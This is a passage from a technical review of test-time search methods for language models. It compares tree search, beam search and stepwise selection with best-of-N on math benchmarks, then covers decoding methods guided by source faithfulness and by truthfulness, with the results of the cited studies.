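Weak early scores do more harm in a search than in best-of-N. Best-of-8 chooses once, and its most accurate version used only the score at the last step, where the correlation is highest. Stepwise selection chooses about nine times per solution, mostly using less reliable scores, and every later candidate builds on the steps already chosen. In the example with two kinds of opening, a perfect scorer that compares one of each raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 70%. A scorer that picks the better opening only 60% of the time raises it to 54%, because the search must continue from the worse one in the other 40% of cases.

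The average ranks of the tree searches fit this explanation. MCTS, which here used only the scores of finished solutions, ranked best. Beam search, which had four prefixes to fall back on, came second, followed by stepwise selection and then best-first search.

### Models trained to reason at length

The Qwen model in those tests writes fairly short solutions of about ten steps. Many newer models learn through reinforcement learning to reason at length, and they often check and correct themselves before answering. *HyPER* (Qiu, Huang et al., 2026) tested tree search on one of these models, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, using the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and comparable computation for each method.

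| Method | Problems solved | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 25 | 83.3% |
| REBASE, 16 branches | 25 | 83.3% |
| REBASE, 8 branches | 24 | 80.0% |
| ETS, guided by a process reward model | 22 | 73.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 22 | 73.3% |

They attribute this to training, which has taught such models to produce one coherent line of reasoning that branching at fixed steps interrupts. Another possible explanation is that the scorers judge this kind of reasoning badly, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two. The gaps are also only one to three problems. In the same paper's main experiments, majority voting over up to 120 solutions per problem from the same model averaged 88.0%.

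Selecting among partial responses can still help these models. HyPER tracks the model's confidence in its tokens instead of scoring steps with a reward model. It stops solutions whose confidence falls too low and branches from the survivors when they become too similar. On AIME 2024, it reached 94.0% with 54% of the tokens used by majority voting. DeepConf, an earlier method that stops weak solutions but does not branch, reached 92.7% with 46%.

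Part of HyPER's advantage comes from its rule for voting on the final answer, which gives more weight to long and confident solutions. On AIME 2025, HyPER reached 96.7% with this rule but 86.7% with an ordinary majority vote, the same as voting among independent solutions, so the search itself added nothing to accuracy there. The search did improve accuracy on HMMT, another competition. Independent solutions with a majority vote reached 66.7%, HyPER with a majority vote reached 73.3%, and the full method reached 76.7%.

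Qiu, Huang and colleagues also found that the model's confidence was similar in right and wrong solutions at first and diverged only near the end. This resembles the pattern in the process reward scores, although the measure is different. If the difference appears late, a method that drops solutions early has little information about which ones are wrong.

A larger comparison gave worse results for beam search. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) used over 30 billion generated tokens from eight open models, six of them trained to reason, on AIME problems and GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA. Widening the beam never brought a lasting improvement. For DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, accuracy dropped sharply once the beam held more than two prefixes. Accuracy declined more gradually for the models without reasoning training,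 and it stayed level or declined for the remaining reasoning models.

A fall in accuracy as computation increases is called inverse scaling. In this case, the search scored text by the model's own probability, without a process reward model. A wider beam finds more probable text, so the decline suggests that the most probable solutions are not the most accurate. He and colleagues' guarantee for beam search assumes that the right beginning is the most probable, and this result is practical evidence against that assumption. It is weaker evidence about searches that use a trained scorer.

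Agarwal and colleagues conclude that no strategy is best for every model. On hard problems, DeepSeek-R1's shorter solutions were right 61% of the time and its longer ones 48%. For Qwen3-32B, the shorter ones were right 22% of the time and the longer ones 45%. A voting rule that favors length, like HyPER's, might therefore help one model and harm another.

### Results in which search wins

Ordinary MCTS can waste a fixed budget by opening new branches when too few tokens remain to finish them. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, tell the search how much of its budget is left. If $B$ is the budget and $C$ the number of tokens generated so far, the remaining share is $\rho = 1 - C/B$. At a prefix $p$, the search chooses the continuation $s$ that maximizes

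$$\frac{\tilde{W}(s,\rho)}{m_s} + \rho\, c\, P(s \mid p)\sqrt{\frac{\ln m_p}{m_s}}$$

Here $m_s$ is the number of nodes in the part of the tree that starts at $s$, $P$ favors continuations with high scores, and $c$ is a constant. The first term is the average score of those nodes plus a bonus for depth. An unfinished node at depth $d$ gets the bonus $(1-\rho)\,d/\hat{d}$, where $\hat{d}$ is the depth at which answers usually appear. Halfway through the budget, a node halfway to the usual depth gets 0.25. The second term rewards exploration and shrinks to zero as the budget runs out. A similar rule makes the search less likely to add new branches late. The search therefore starts broad and then concentrates on finishing its best solutions.

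Miyamoto and colleagues compared this method with ordinary MCTS and with best-of-N at budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens per problem. All three methods used the same 7-billion-parameter process reward model. They used only the MATH-500 problems of the highest difficulty and switched off Qwen3-32B's long reasoning. The table gives the average over the three budgets.

| Base policy | Problems | Best-of-N | Ordinary MCTS | Budget-guided MCTS |
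|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.7% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 66.6% | 64.5% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | MATH-500 | 76.5% | 75.8% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 16.7% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 and 2025 | 28.5% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

Ordinary MCTS scored lower than best-of-N in five of the six rows, while the budget-guided version beat best-of-N in all six. The gains are small, and a difference of 0.9 points on the 60 AIME problems is about half a problem. Some of the gain may come from revision, because when the search continues from a finished answer, it adds a sentence prompting the model to think about the problem again, which ordinary best-of-N does not do.

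Equal output tokens also don't guarantee equal computation, because the budget leaves out the scorer. The survey by Wei and colleagues proposes reporting an approximate total:

$$C_{\text{total}} \approx 2P_{\text{policy}}T_{\text{policy}} + 2P_{\text{eval}}T_{\text{eval}} + C_{\text{verify}}$$

$P$ is the number of parameters of the base policy or the scorer, $T$ is the number of tokens it processes, and $C_{\text{verify}}$ covers other checks, such as running a program. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter model writes ten-step solutions and the scorer has 7 billion parameters. In best-of-N, the scorer reads each solution once. If the scorer rereads the whole prefix after every step of a search, it reads $1 + 2 + \dots + 10 = 55$ steps per solution instead of 10, and the total computation is about three times as large. Storing the scorer's earlier results would avoid most of this extra work but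 take memory.

Miyamoto and colleagues found a much larger advantage for search on 120 university physics questions. Ordinary MCTS reached 23.7% accuracy with Qwen2.5-7B and 32.6% with Qwen3-32B, compared with 14.7% and 24.0% for repeated sampling. But they had no reward model for partial physics solutions, so they scored each prefix by the share of five rollouts that matched the reference answer. The search therefore used the reference answers, while repeated sampling relied on a majority vote that did not. Like the simulations by Chen, White and colleagues, the result shows what search can do with a nearly perfect scorer, but no such scorer exists for a question whose answer is unknown.

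A simpler search makes only one early choice and bases it on many rollouts. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, compare openings of 100 tokens. With a budget of 1,000 responses, their method works roughly as follows:

1. Write about 66 complete responses and keep the openings of the best seven or eight.
2. Write about 66 responses from each of these openings and score them with an ordinary reward model.
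3. Predict the highest reward that each opening would give with a much larger number of samples.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on the most promising opening, and return the best response found at any stage.

The prediction treats the upper end of an opening's rewards as part of a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected highest reward among $N$ responses is then

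$$\hat{V}_N = \mu + \sigma E(N)$$

where $E(N)$ is the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. If one opening has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, the steadier opening is better for a single response. With 100 responses, $E(N)$ is about 2.5, so the more variable opening is expected to reach 5.0 and the steadier one only 3.5.

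Li, Qian and Mou summed the best reward for each of the 30 problems on AIME 2024. With 1,000 responses per problem, the search totalled 120.2 and best-of-N 92.9 for a 1-billion-parameter model, compared with 256.0 and 247.1 for a 7-billion-parameter model. The rule for choosing an opening strongly affected the search's total. With the smaller model and 500 responses, the search reached 91.2 using the predicted maximum and 61.5 using the average reward.

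These totals measure reward, not accuracy, and the same reward model guided the search. The search finds higher-scoring responses with the same number of samples, but overoptimization could mean that some of the higher scores don't reflect more correct answers. The method avoids one weakness of process reward models because it scores only finished text.

A tree can also improve the set of candidates without any scorer. *Entropy-Tree* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) branches at tokens where the model is uncertain and which also seem important, judging by the model's attention. Each branch starts with a different token from among the most probable, so the branches are certain to differ. Across three Qwen2.5 models and seven sets of problems, 20 branches had higher coverage than 20 independent solutions in 15 of the 21 comparisons, equal coverage in four and lower coverage in two. For the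 7-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, coverage rose from 80.6% to 83.4%, and branching at random places did significantly worse. Sharing a prefix therefore need not reduce useful variety, though these figures measure coverage, not selection.

### When search is worth the computation

In their August 2026 survey, Wei and colleagues conclude that tree search works best when a program can reliably check the finished result or when the scorer is very accurate. Mathematics and programming often meet this condition, and the gains reported for MCTS there are commonly 10 to 40% over greedy decoding. These gains are not measured against best-of-N, which also improves with a reliable final check.

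The survey lists three situations in which search is a poor choice. If the score is only weakly related to correctness, search favors wrong responses that score well, and more computation can lower accuracy. If the problem is short or easy, search can improve little. If scoring takes most of the computation, the search cannot go deep enough to be useful. Wei and colleagues recommend best-of-N or a vote among a few samples in these cases. When search is appropriate, they suggest spending about 20 to 30% of the computation on scoring.

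The experiments mostly support this advice, but they also show that a reliable final check is not enough. The perfect scorer in the simulations gave the search no guidance until a rollout succeeded, and the process reward model in the tests on 23 sets was more reliable at the end of a solution than in the middle. To beat best-of-N, a search also needs a way to tell early which solutions are promising, or enough rollouts to find out. For open-ended text that no program can check for correctness, Wei and colleagues report that search usually improves only marginally on strong decoding methods.

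## Does it keep answers closer to a source text the model is given?

When a model summarises an article or answers a question from documents, a scorer can check each new piece of text against the source, so it needs no other facts. Most open-ended text can't be checked this way before it is finished, so these tasks should favour selection among partial responses. Studies since 2023 mostly find that this selection produces more faithful text than ordinary decoding. It is much less clear whether it beats best-of-N, because the studies generally did not also use the same scorer to choose among complete responses.

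### Choosing among complete summaries

Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) provide some early evidence in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*. They tested BART, a 406-million-parameter summarisation model, on two standard sets of news articles, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum. On CNN/Daily Mail, a classifier of factual consistency gave an average score of 84 to summaries from ordinary beam search, which ranks prefixes by the model's own probability. Greedy decoding scored 70 and random sampling 54. Best-of-N usually relies on random sampling for variety, so with a model like this its candidates start out less faithful than a greedy summary.

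Wan and colleagues also found that wider beams contained more faithful summaries, but the summary that the model ranked first hardly improved. They therefore re-ranked the ten finished candidates with a weighted combination of four automatic measures, fitting the weights to human judgements. Re-ranking by a single measure tended to improve the score on that measure and worsen the others. Re-ranking with the combination made summaries more faithful on both datasets, and human raters agreed.

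Their second method chooses tokens during generation. For each candidate next token, the model greedily completes the summary, a scorer rates the result, and the program adds this rating to the log probability of the prefix. They used this single rollout per candidate because existing measures worked poorly on partial summaries. This method also improved faithfulness, but it used a different scorer from the re-ranking, so comparing the two methods does not isolate the effect of choosing during generation.

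Later work suggests that selection among complete responses could still improve. In *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization* (2026), choosing the summary most similar to the other candidates closed about half the gap between the baseline and an ideal choice on one measure. *PRO-Step* sampled 128 chains of reasoning over retrieved documents for each question and ranked them with process reward models made for mathematics or general subjects. With these scorers, best-of-N picked flawed but high-scoring chains more often as the number of candidates grew. A scorer trained to check reasoning against the retrieved documents filtered out many of these chains.

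### Choosing one sentence at a time

Malon and Zhu (2024), in *Self-Consistent Decoding for More Factual Open Responses*, tested stepwise selection with a very simple scorer. Their method, Sample & Select, samples five candidates for each sentence and keeps the one whose words appear in the most candidates. If sentence $s_i$ has $m_i$ words $w_i^1, \dots, w_i^{m_i}$, its score is

$$\frac{1}{m_i}\sum_{j=1}^{m_i}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathbf{1}[\,w_i^j \text{ appears in } s_k\,]$$

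If four candidates have Smith scoring a goal and one has Jones, the word "Smith" gets 4 points and "Jones" gets 1. The scoring method does not use the article and, like HUMBR, relies on agreement between samples.

Two of the baselines rank complete responses, one by average log probability and the other by how well the responses support each other. Another baseline, called "independent", generates complete responses and then chooses each sentence by word overlap, so later sentences are not written to follow the chosen ones. The table shows results for Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters on 175 articles from each dataset. SummaC measures how well the article entails the summary. QAFactEval generates questions from the summary and checks whether the article gives the same answers.

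| Method | CNN/Daily Mail, SummaC | CNN/Daily Mail, QAFactEval | XSum, SummaC | XSum, QAFactEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | .447 | .595 | .356 | .580 |
| Beam search by probability | .474 | .637 | .386 | .616 |
| Complete responses ranked by probability | .464 | .628 | .380 | .607 |
| Complete responses ranked by mutual support | .453 | .590 | .358 | .576 |
| Independent | .510 | .596 | .394 | .568 |
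| Sample & Select | .619 | .642 | .522 | .600 |

Sample & Select led by a wide margin on SummaC. On QAFactEval, it scored slightly higher than the better method of ranking complete responses on CNN/Daily Mail, and slightly lower on XSum. With Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, it again led on SummaC but scored lower than that ranking method on QAFactEval for both datasets.

Neither measure is clearly better, since both predicted human judgements of individual sentences about equally well. They make different mistakes, though. SummaC tends to reject a true sentence that combines facts from several places in the article. QAFactEval can miss the error when a summary links facts wrongly. For example, one summary said a footballer had missed the Premier League since 2006, when he had actually missed the World Cup that year. A method that favours common words may produce sentences that closely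 match single sentences in the article, which would help its SummaC score more than its QAFactEval score.

Sample & Select's advantage over the independent control is more consistent, appearing on both measures, on both datasets and with both models. Both methods use the same word-overlap scorer, so continuing from the chosen sentence seems to help. But the independent control is not best-of-N, because it can join sentences from different responses that don't fit together. Choosing one complete response by word overlap would have been a better control. Like the independent control, *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) selects sentences after generation, using a factuality score and a fixed budget.

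Malon and Zhu also asked people to check every sentence of Llama 2's summaries of 50 articles. They included only the four methods with the highest SummaC scores, which left out both methods that rank complete responses.

| Method | CNN/Daily Mail, no error | CNN/Daily Mail, contradicted or unsupported | XSum, no error | XSum, contradicted or unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search by probability | 69.0% | 12.6% | 73.9% | 8.5% |
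| Independent | 68.6% | 16.1% | 73.2% | 11.2% |
| Sample & Select | 74.7% | 8.1% | 74.1% | 8.6% |

Most of the other errors were sentences that raters called meaningless, such as the "Sure!" that Llama 2 often began with. On CNN/Daily Mail, Sample & Select had half as many contradicted or unsupported sentences as the independent control. On XSum, it was no better than beam search, even though its SummaC score was much higher.

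### Choosing a few tokens at a time

A scorer can also look inside the model. As a language model writes, its attention heads assign weights to earlier tokens, which determine how much each one influences the next. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, suspected that a model is more likely to invent details when it pays too little attention to the source. For each head, they compared the average weight on the source tokens with the average weight on the tokens already written:

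$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{A_{\text{source}}}{A_{\text{source}} + A_{\text{written}}}$$

The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 has 1,024 attention heads, so each token gives 1,024 ratios. A linear classifier uses each head's average ratio over a chunk of text to estimate the probability that the source supports that chunk. Chuang and colleagues trained the classifier on about 1,000 CNN/Daily Mail summaries in which GPT-4o had marked the unsupported parts. At each step, the base policy samples eight continuations of eight tokens each, and the program keeps the one with the highest estimated probability.

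On 1,000 XSum articles, the share of summaries without unsupported content rose from 49.0% with greedy decoding to 58.6%. GPT-4o judged the summaries, and people agreed with 97% of its judgements in a smaller check. Accuracy on questions answered from three documents rose from 71.2% to 74.2%. With a linear mapping between the two models' attention heads, the classifier also worked on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 without retraining, but the gain on XSum was only 3.2 points.

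The same search procedure was also run with other scorers and different chunk lengths. The table gives the share of XSum summaries judged correct, and the share with greedy decoding was 49.0%.

| Scorer | 4 tokens | 8 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookback Lens | 53.2% | 58.6% | 57.7% |
| Entailment model trained on 731,000 examples | 57.3% | 59.0% | 62.1% |
| Classifier on the model's 28th layer | 47.2% | 48.9% | 47.1% |

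The classifier in the last row uses the model's internal activations instead of its attention. Its failure to improve faithfulness shows that sampling eight chunks and keeping one isn't enough. An entailment model that Chuang and colleagues trained on the same small dataset as the Lookback Lens did even worse, with 44.1% at eight tokens.

The large entailment model did best with the longest chunks, perhaps because it was trained on complete sentences. If each chunk were as long as the summary, the method would be best-of-8 and would generate about the same amount of text. Chuang and colleagues did not test this, so the experiment doesn't show whether choosing among chunks as the summary is written works better than choosing among finished summaries. The search also generated about eight times as much text as the greedy decoding it was compared with.

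### Tree search over tokens

*KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) used Monte Carlo tree search to choose every token, with the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5-XL as the base policy. For each token, it runs 50 simulations. Each simulation extends the tree and scores a prefix with a classifier instead of finishing it with a rollout. The program then adds the most-visited token and searches again from there.

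The classifier estimates whether the source will support the finished text. Choi and colleagues trained it on artificial errors, for example by having a model complete half of a good response using the wrong source. They labeled every token before the first unsupported one 1 and the rest 0, which avoids penalizing a sound opening for a later mistake. This labeling also assumes that a response cannot recover from an error, which is reasonable if even one unsupported statement makes the whole response unfaithful.

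The experiments separate the effect of the tree from that of the classifier. They compare tree search with a simpler method that only uses the classifier's score to adjust the probability of each next token. Both methods were also run with an older kind of classifier, trained on text cut off at random points. The table shows automatic scores out of 100 for how well the source supports the response. The source was a Wikipedia passage for dialogue and a CNN/Daily Mail article for summaries.

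| Method | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 75.7 | 86.0 |
| Older classifier, token by token | 83.5 | 90.6 |
| Older classifier, tree search | 83.9 | 94.3 |
| New classifier, token by token | 87.9 | 96.6 |
| New classifier, tree search (KCTS) | 91.8 | 96.0 |

The new classifier improved results in every comparison. Adding tree search to it raised scores by about 4 points in dialogue but not in summaries, and required far more computation. Dialogue naturalness also fell from 71.7 without guidance to 62.3 with KCTS. Much of the improvement in TreeBoN likewise came from a better way of scoring prefixes.

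Human raters scored how well the source text supported each output, out of 3. Dialogue responses averaged 2.37 with KCTS, 1.95 without guidance and 2.19 with the older classifier applied token by token. For summaries, the averages were 2.97, 2.60 and 2.90. Two of the three raters co-wrote the paper.

Another test provides some of the clearest evidence that early choices matter. Choi and colleagues used KCTS for only the first few tokens of a dialogue response of up to 32 tokens, then generated the rest by ordinary sampling.

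| Tokens chosen by KCTS | Support score |
|---|---|
| None | 75.7 |
| First 5 | 85.9 |
| First 10 | 86.4 |
| First 16 | 90.0 |
| All 32 | 91.8 |

The first five tokens account for 10 of the 16 points gained. A good opening may lead the model to use the source in the rest of the response. It may also lead the model to copy, since similarity between the response and the source passage rose from 37% to 48% with only five guided tokens. Copied text is faithful to the source but may be less useful in a conversation.

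Choi and colleagues did not compare KCTS with best-of-N, although they had a classifier for complete responses. With 50 simulations per token, KCTS runs the base policy about as often as generating 50 complete responses would. Unguided dialogue responses had an average classifier score of 0.89, and KCTS responses averaged 0.98. If all scores were close to 0 or 1 and every response had the same chance of a high score, the better of two complete unguided responses would average 0.99. Some prompts are probably harder than others, so the true figure may be lower, but best-of-N might still have matched KCTS's score with much less computation.

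### A scorer trained to check unfinished sentences

*PrefixNLI* (Harary, Hirsch and colleagues, 2025) trains an entailment model directly on prefixes. A prefix counts as supported if some sensible continuation would make it a complete text that follows from the source, so a claim isn't penalised just for being incomplete. Once a prefix contains an unsupported detail, it counts as unsupported even if later text corrects the error.

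The scorer, MiniTruePrefixes, has 1 billion parameters. It learned from summaries in which GPT-4 had marked the first unsupported phrase or deliberately inserted one. During generation, it estimates the probability $p_i$ that the prefix would still be supported after candidate token $i$. If $p_i$ is below 0.5, the method lowers the token's logit $\ell_i$, the number from which the model computes its probability:

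$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i + 5\,\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

This divides the token's odds relative to an unpenalised token by about 8 when $p_i = 0.4$ and by about 1,000 when $p_i = 0.2$. Tokens with $p_i$ above 0.5 keep their original logits, because rewarding them as well made the summaries worse. The method then keeps the three prefixes with the highest adjusted probability.

The table shows the share of sentences in XSum summaries that a separate 7-billion-parameter entailment model judged supported. The middle column shows results for a version of the scorer trained only on complete text.

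| Base policy (Llama 3 family) | Ordinary decoding | Scorer trained on complete text | Scorer trained on prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 66.7% | 72.4% | 74.8% |
| 3 billion parameters | 76.2% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| 8 billion parameters | 81.5% | 79.7% | 87.0% |

Training on prefixes mattered most for the largest model, where the other scorer did more harm than good. A stronger model makes fewer errors, so false alarms probably matter more. On CNN/Daily Mail, the gains were 7.5, 5.7 and 2.9 points. GPT-4.1 also rated the summaries as more faithful, but on CNN/Daily Mail its average rating for the largest model rose only from 3.87 to 3.90 out of 5, within the margin of error.

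MiniTruePrefixes is still far from reliable. On prefixes of real summaries, its F1 score for detecting unsupported text was 47.6, compared with 27.5 for the version trained on complete text. For prefixes covering less than a third of a sentence, the scores were 27.0 and 4.9. But Harary and colleagues examined 60 of its mistakes and found that only a few seemed to come from prefixes that were too short to judge. Most were common errors of entailment models, such as classifying a sentence as supported because it shared many words with the source.

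They also tested the lookahead method of Wan and colleagues, which scores a completed summary for each candidate token. With the 1-billion-parameter model on XSum, it reached 70.9%, compared with 72.4% for scoring the prefix directly with the same entailment model and 74.8% for the scorer trained on prefixes. These results are consistent with the argument that a search should choose by the expected quality of the finished response, because one greedy completion is a noisy estimate of that quality. The completion can also contain an error that the search would avoid later, in which case lookahead penalises a prefix that is still sound.

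Lookahead took 114 seconds per summary, compared with 4.8 for the prefix scorer and 1.7 for ordinary decoding. In that time, the model could have written about 65 complete summaries, so best-of-65 would have been a natural comparison. A fair comparison for the prefix scorer would use far fewer summaries. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it raised the time per summary only from 5.3 to 7.2 seconds, which isn't enough extra time to write a second summary. Best-of-N might still be competitive, because a graphics processor can write several summaries at once with little delay, but Harary and colleagues did not test it.

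### Sentence search with the model's own probabilities

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, Discriminate, Evolve*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to write answers from retrieved passages and to give faithful sentences a higher probability than unfaithful ones with the same prefix. They used the model in a beam search over sentences, with three prefixes and three candidate sentences for each. They scored each sentence by its average log probability per token, without a separate scorer.

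The same trained model was also run with simpler decoding methods, so the effect of the search can be separated from the effect of training. The table shows results on ASQA, whose questions call for paragraph-long answers, and ConFiQA, whose passages contain deliberately false facts.

| Decoding | ASQA, supported | ConFiQA, supported | ConFiQA, answer matches the passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 69.2 | 70.2 | 73.7% |
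| Beam search over tokens | 79.4 | 69.3 | 81.0% |
| Search over sentences | 82.0 | 80.7 | 84.6% |

On ASQA, ordinary beam search over tokens provided most of the improvement. On ConFiQA, only the search over sentences raised the support score, though both methods improved another measure of faithfulness. The search over sentences also considers more candidates, so part of its advantage may come from extra computation. Li and colleagues did not test best-of-N with the same scorer, which would mean sampling complete answers and choosing the one with the highest average log probability.

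These gains contrast with the mathematics results in which wider beams lowered accuracy. Training here taught the model to assign higher probabilities to text that agrees with the passages, which may make probability a better score for ranking candidate responses. Because the ConFiQA passages are false, a model that follows them more closely also gives more false answers.

### Finding more errors or inventing them

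Faithfulness can also conflict with completeness. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model OpenAI trained to review computer code. Its critiques quote parts of a program, which is the source text here, and comment on possible bugs. A longer critique may catch a serious bug that a short one overlooks, but it is also more likely to include invented bugs or trivial complaints.

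Their search, Force Sampling Beam Search, builds critiques as follows:

1. Make the model begin a quotation from the code, so that it has to comment on something, and sample four critiques.
2. Score them with a reward model trained on human rankings and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end marker from each, make the model begin another quotation, and sample four continuations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four rounds of sampling.
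5. Choose among all the critiques from every round, not just the last.

The first round produces 4 critiques and each of the other three produces 8, for a total of 28. Every candidate is a complete critique when the reward model scores it, so the search avoids much of the difficulty of scoring unfinished text. Continuing a critique means adding more comments. This works because a critique is a list that can end after any item, unlike most explanations or proofs.

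The final choice maximises the reward model's score plus a bonus for each quoted passage:

$$\text{reward score} + \lambda \times \text{number of quoted passages}$$

In an invented example, a critique with three quotations has a reward of 2.0 and one with five has a reward of 1.4. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the shorter critique scores higher, 2.6 to 2.4. With $\lambda = 0.4$, the longer one does, 3.4 to 3.2. McAleese and colleagues tried four values of $\lambda$, which gave averages of two to five quotations per critique. Larger values made the critiques more comprehensive but also added more invented bugs and trivial complaints. The user can therefore change the balance between comprehensiveness and these errors without retraining the model. McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for people who use the critiques to judge code.

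On programs where people had already found a bug, CriticGPT without the search made few false claims but was sometimes less comprehensive than ChatGPT. The search, using the same reward model, made both models' critiques more comprehensive, but ChatGPT could not match CriticGPT's lowest rates of false claims. People who edited CriticGPT's critiques, often by deleting comments, achieved a better balance between comprehensiveness and false claims than either model alone.

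The main comparison was between critiques from the search and single critiques from the same model. Comparing the search with best-of-28, using the same reward model and length bonus, would test whether building the critique in rounds helps. Best-of-28 might have trouble producing long critiques, because CriticGPT normally stops after a few comments unless the search makes it continue. Part of the search's gain in comprehensiveness may therefore come from forcing the model to write more, rather than from dropping weak critiques early.

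## Does it make answers from the model's own knowledge more truthful?

When the prompt contains no source text, the scorer needs another basis for judging whether an answer is true. Studies since 2025 have used a stronger model, a larger model from the same family, or signals from inside the base policy. Most report more accurate answers than ordinary decoding, but only one directly compares tree search with best-of-N using the same scorer. In that study, tree search could generate up to 50 times as many responses as best-of-N.

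### Tree search against best-of-20

*Think More, Hallucinate Less* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents HaluSearch, a Monte Carlo tree search that builds a response one sentence at a time. At each expansion, the base policy writes 10 candidate sentences and then 5 rollouts from each. A scorer rates every finished response for hallucination, from 1 (no risk) to 5 (very high risk), and a candidate's value is the average score of its rollouts. The search stops after 20 iterations, or sooner if it finds a finished response with a good enough score.

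In the main experiment, GPT-4 did the scoring for both the tree search and best-of-20. It also judged the final answers, this time with access to the reference answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The last three datasets are in Chinese.

| Dataset | Llama-3.1-8B: one sample | Best-of-20 | Tree search | Qwen2-7B: one sample | Best-of-20 | Tree search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
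| HaluEval-QA | 35.6 | 37.8 | 45.4 | 34.0 | 39.0 | 43.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 24.5 | 43.5 | 47.5 | 26.5 | 37.5 | 45.1 |
| SimpleQA | 3.0 | 5.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 12.5 |
| HalluQA | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.5 | 32.0 | 35.4 | 43.7 |
| ChineseSimpleQA | 15.5 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 28.5 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| ChineseFactEval | 29.6 | 35.6 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 64.0 | 70.4 |

Tree search scored higher in all 12 comparisons, by about 5 points on average. This is the most direct evidence for choosing early, but the budgets were very unequal. The first iteration alone produces 50 finished responses, and 20 iterations can produce 1,000.

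As a rough estimate, best-of-N would overtake the tree search in 9 of the 12 comparisons if it used 1,000 samples instead of 20 and kept improving at the same rate per doubling on each dataset. For example, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose 19 points between 1 and 20 samples, or about 4.4 points per doubling, and going from 20 to 1,000 samples would take another 5.6 doublings. The estimate favors best-of-N, because its gains usually shrink and some searches will have stopped well before 1,000 rollouts. Extra sampling is least likely to explain the other three results (Llama on HaluEval-QA, and Qwen on SimpleQA and HalluQA), where 20 samples hardly improved on one and the tree search still gained 6 to 8 points.

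A fair control would be to return the highest-scoring rollout, which needs no extra generation because GPT-4 has already scored them all. This would show whether the tree's final path is any better than the best response found during the search. Separately, two of the tree's results for Qwen, on HaluEval-QA and TruthfulQA, don't fit the number of questions that the other results in the same column imply, so the methods may not have answered exactly the same questions.

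Cheng and colleagues also trained scorers to replace GPT-4, using the same model as the base policy. One version outputs only a score, while the other writes a critique first. GPT-4 was given the reference answers when it produced the training ratings, but the trained scorers work without them.

| Scorer in the tree search | Llama, TruthfulQA | Llama, SimpleQA | Qwen, TruthfulQA | Qwen, SimpleQA |
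|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 47.5% | 8.5% | 45.1% | 12.5% |
| Trained, score only | 45.5% | 7.5% | 40.0% | 6.5% |
| Trained, critique first | 50.0% | 7.9% | 50.5% | 8.5% |

The critique clearly helps, as it did for process reward models in mathematics. A small model that checks text from its own model family can even beat GPT-4 as a scorer on TruthfulQA. However, its training data included 500 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, and the remaining questions, used for testing, were very similar. GPT-4 remained the better scorer on SimpleQA, which supplied no training questions. Cheng and colleagues did not run best-of-N with the trained scorers.

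The search is slow. With a trained scorer, it took 53 seconds per question on HaluEval-QA and reached 42.6% accuracy. Cheng and colleagues then trained another model to decide which questions and sentences needed a search. At the strictest setting, this cut the time to 25 seconds but lowered accuracy to 37.6%, almost the same as best-of-20 with GPT-4 as the scorer.

### A larger model as monitor

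Chang, Cao and Lin (2025), in *Monitoring Decoding*, argue that resampling complete answers is wasteful because only a few tokens cause most errors. Their method lets the base policy write $m$ tokens and then checks them with a larger model from the same family, called the monitor. If $p$ is the base policy's probability for a token and $p^*$ the monitor's, the program accepts the segment when

$$\sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s\,\frac{p^*(y_s)}{p(y_s)} \;\ge\; \gamma_0 \sum_{s=1}^{m} w_s$$

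The weights $w_s$ shrink with the token's position, an idea taken from TreeBoN. Well into a response they are nearly equal, so the rule accepts a segment if the average ratio is at least $\gamma_0$. Suppose the two models agree on two tokens, but the third is a date to which the base policy gives a probability of 0.9 and the monitor 0.09. The ratios are 1, 1 and 0.1, which average 0.7, so a threshold of 0.8 would reject the segment. However, a ratio has no upper limit, so a token with a much higher probability under the monitor than under the base policy can raise the average enough for a segment with a doubtful token to pass.

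After a rejection, a small tree search rewrites the segment token by token. It extends each remaining prefix with the base policy's most probable next tokens (two in the main experiments), keeps the prefixes with the highest monitor scores, and finally adds the best one to the response.

The table shows the percentage of answers to 409 TruthfulQA questions that were truthful, as judged by GPT-4o. The baselines include universal self-consistency and a fine-grained version of it, which writes a new answer from the content that several complete answers share.

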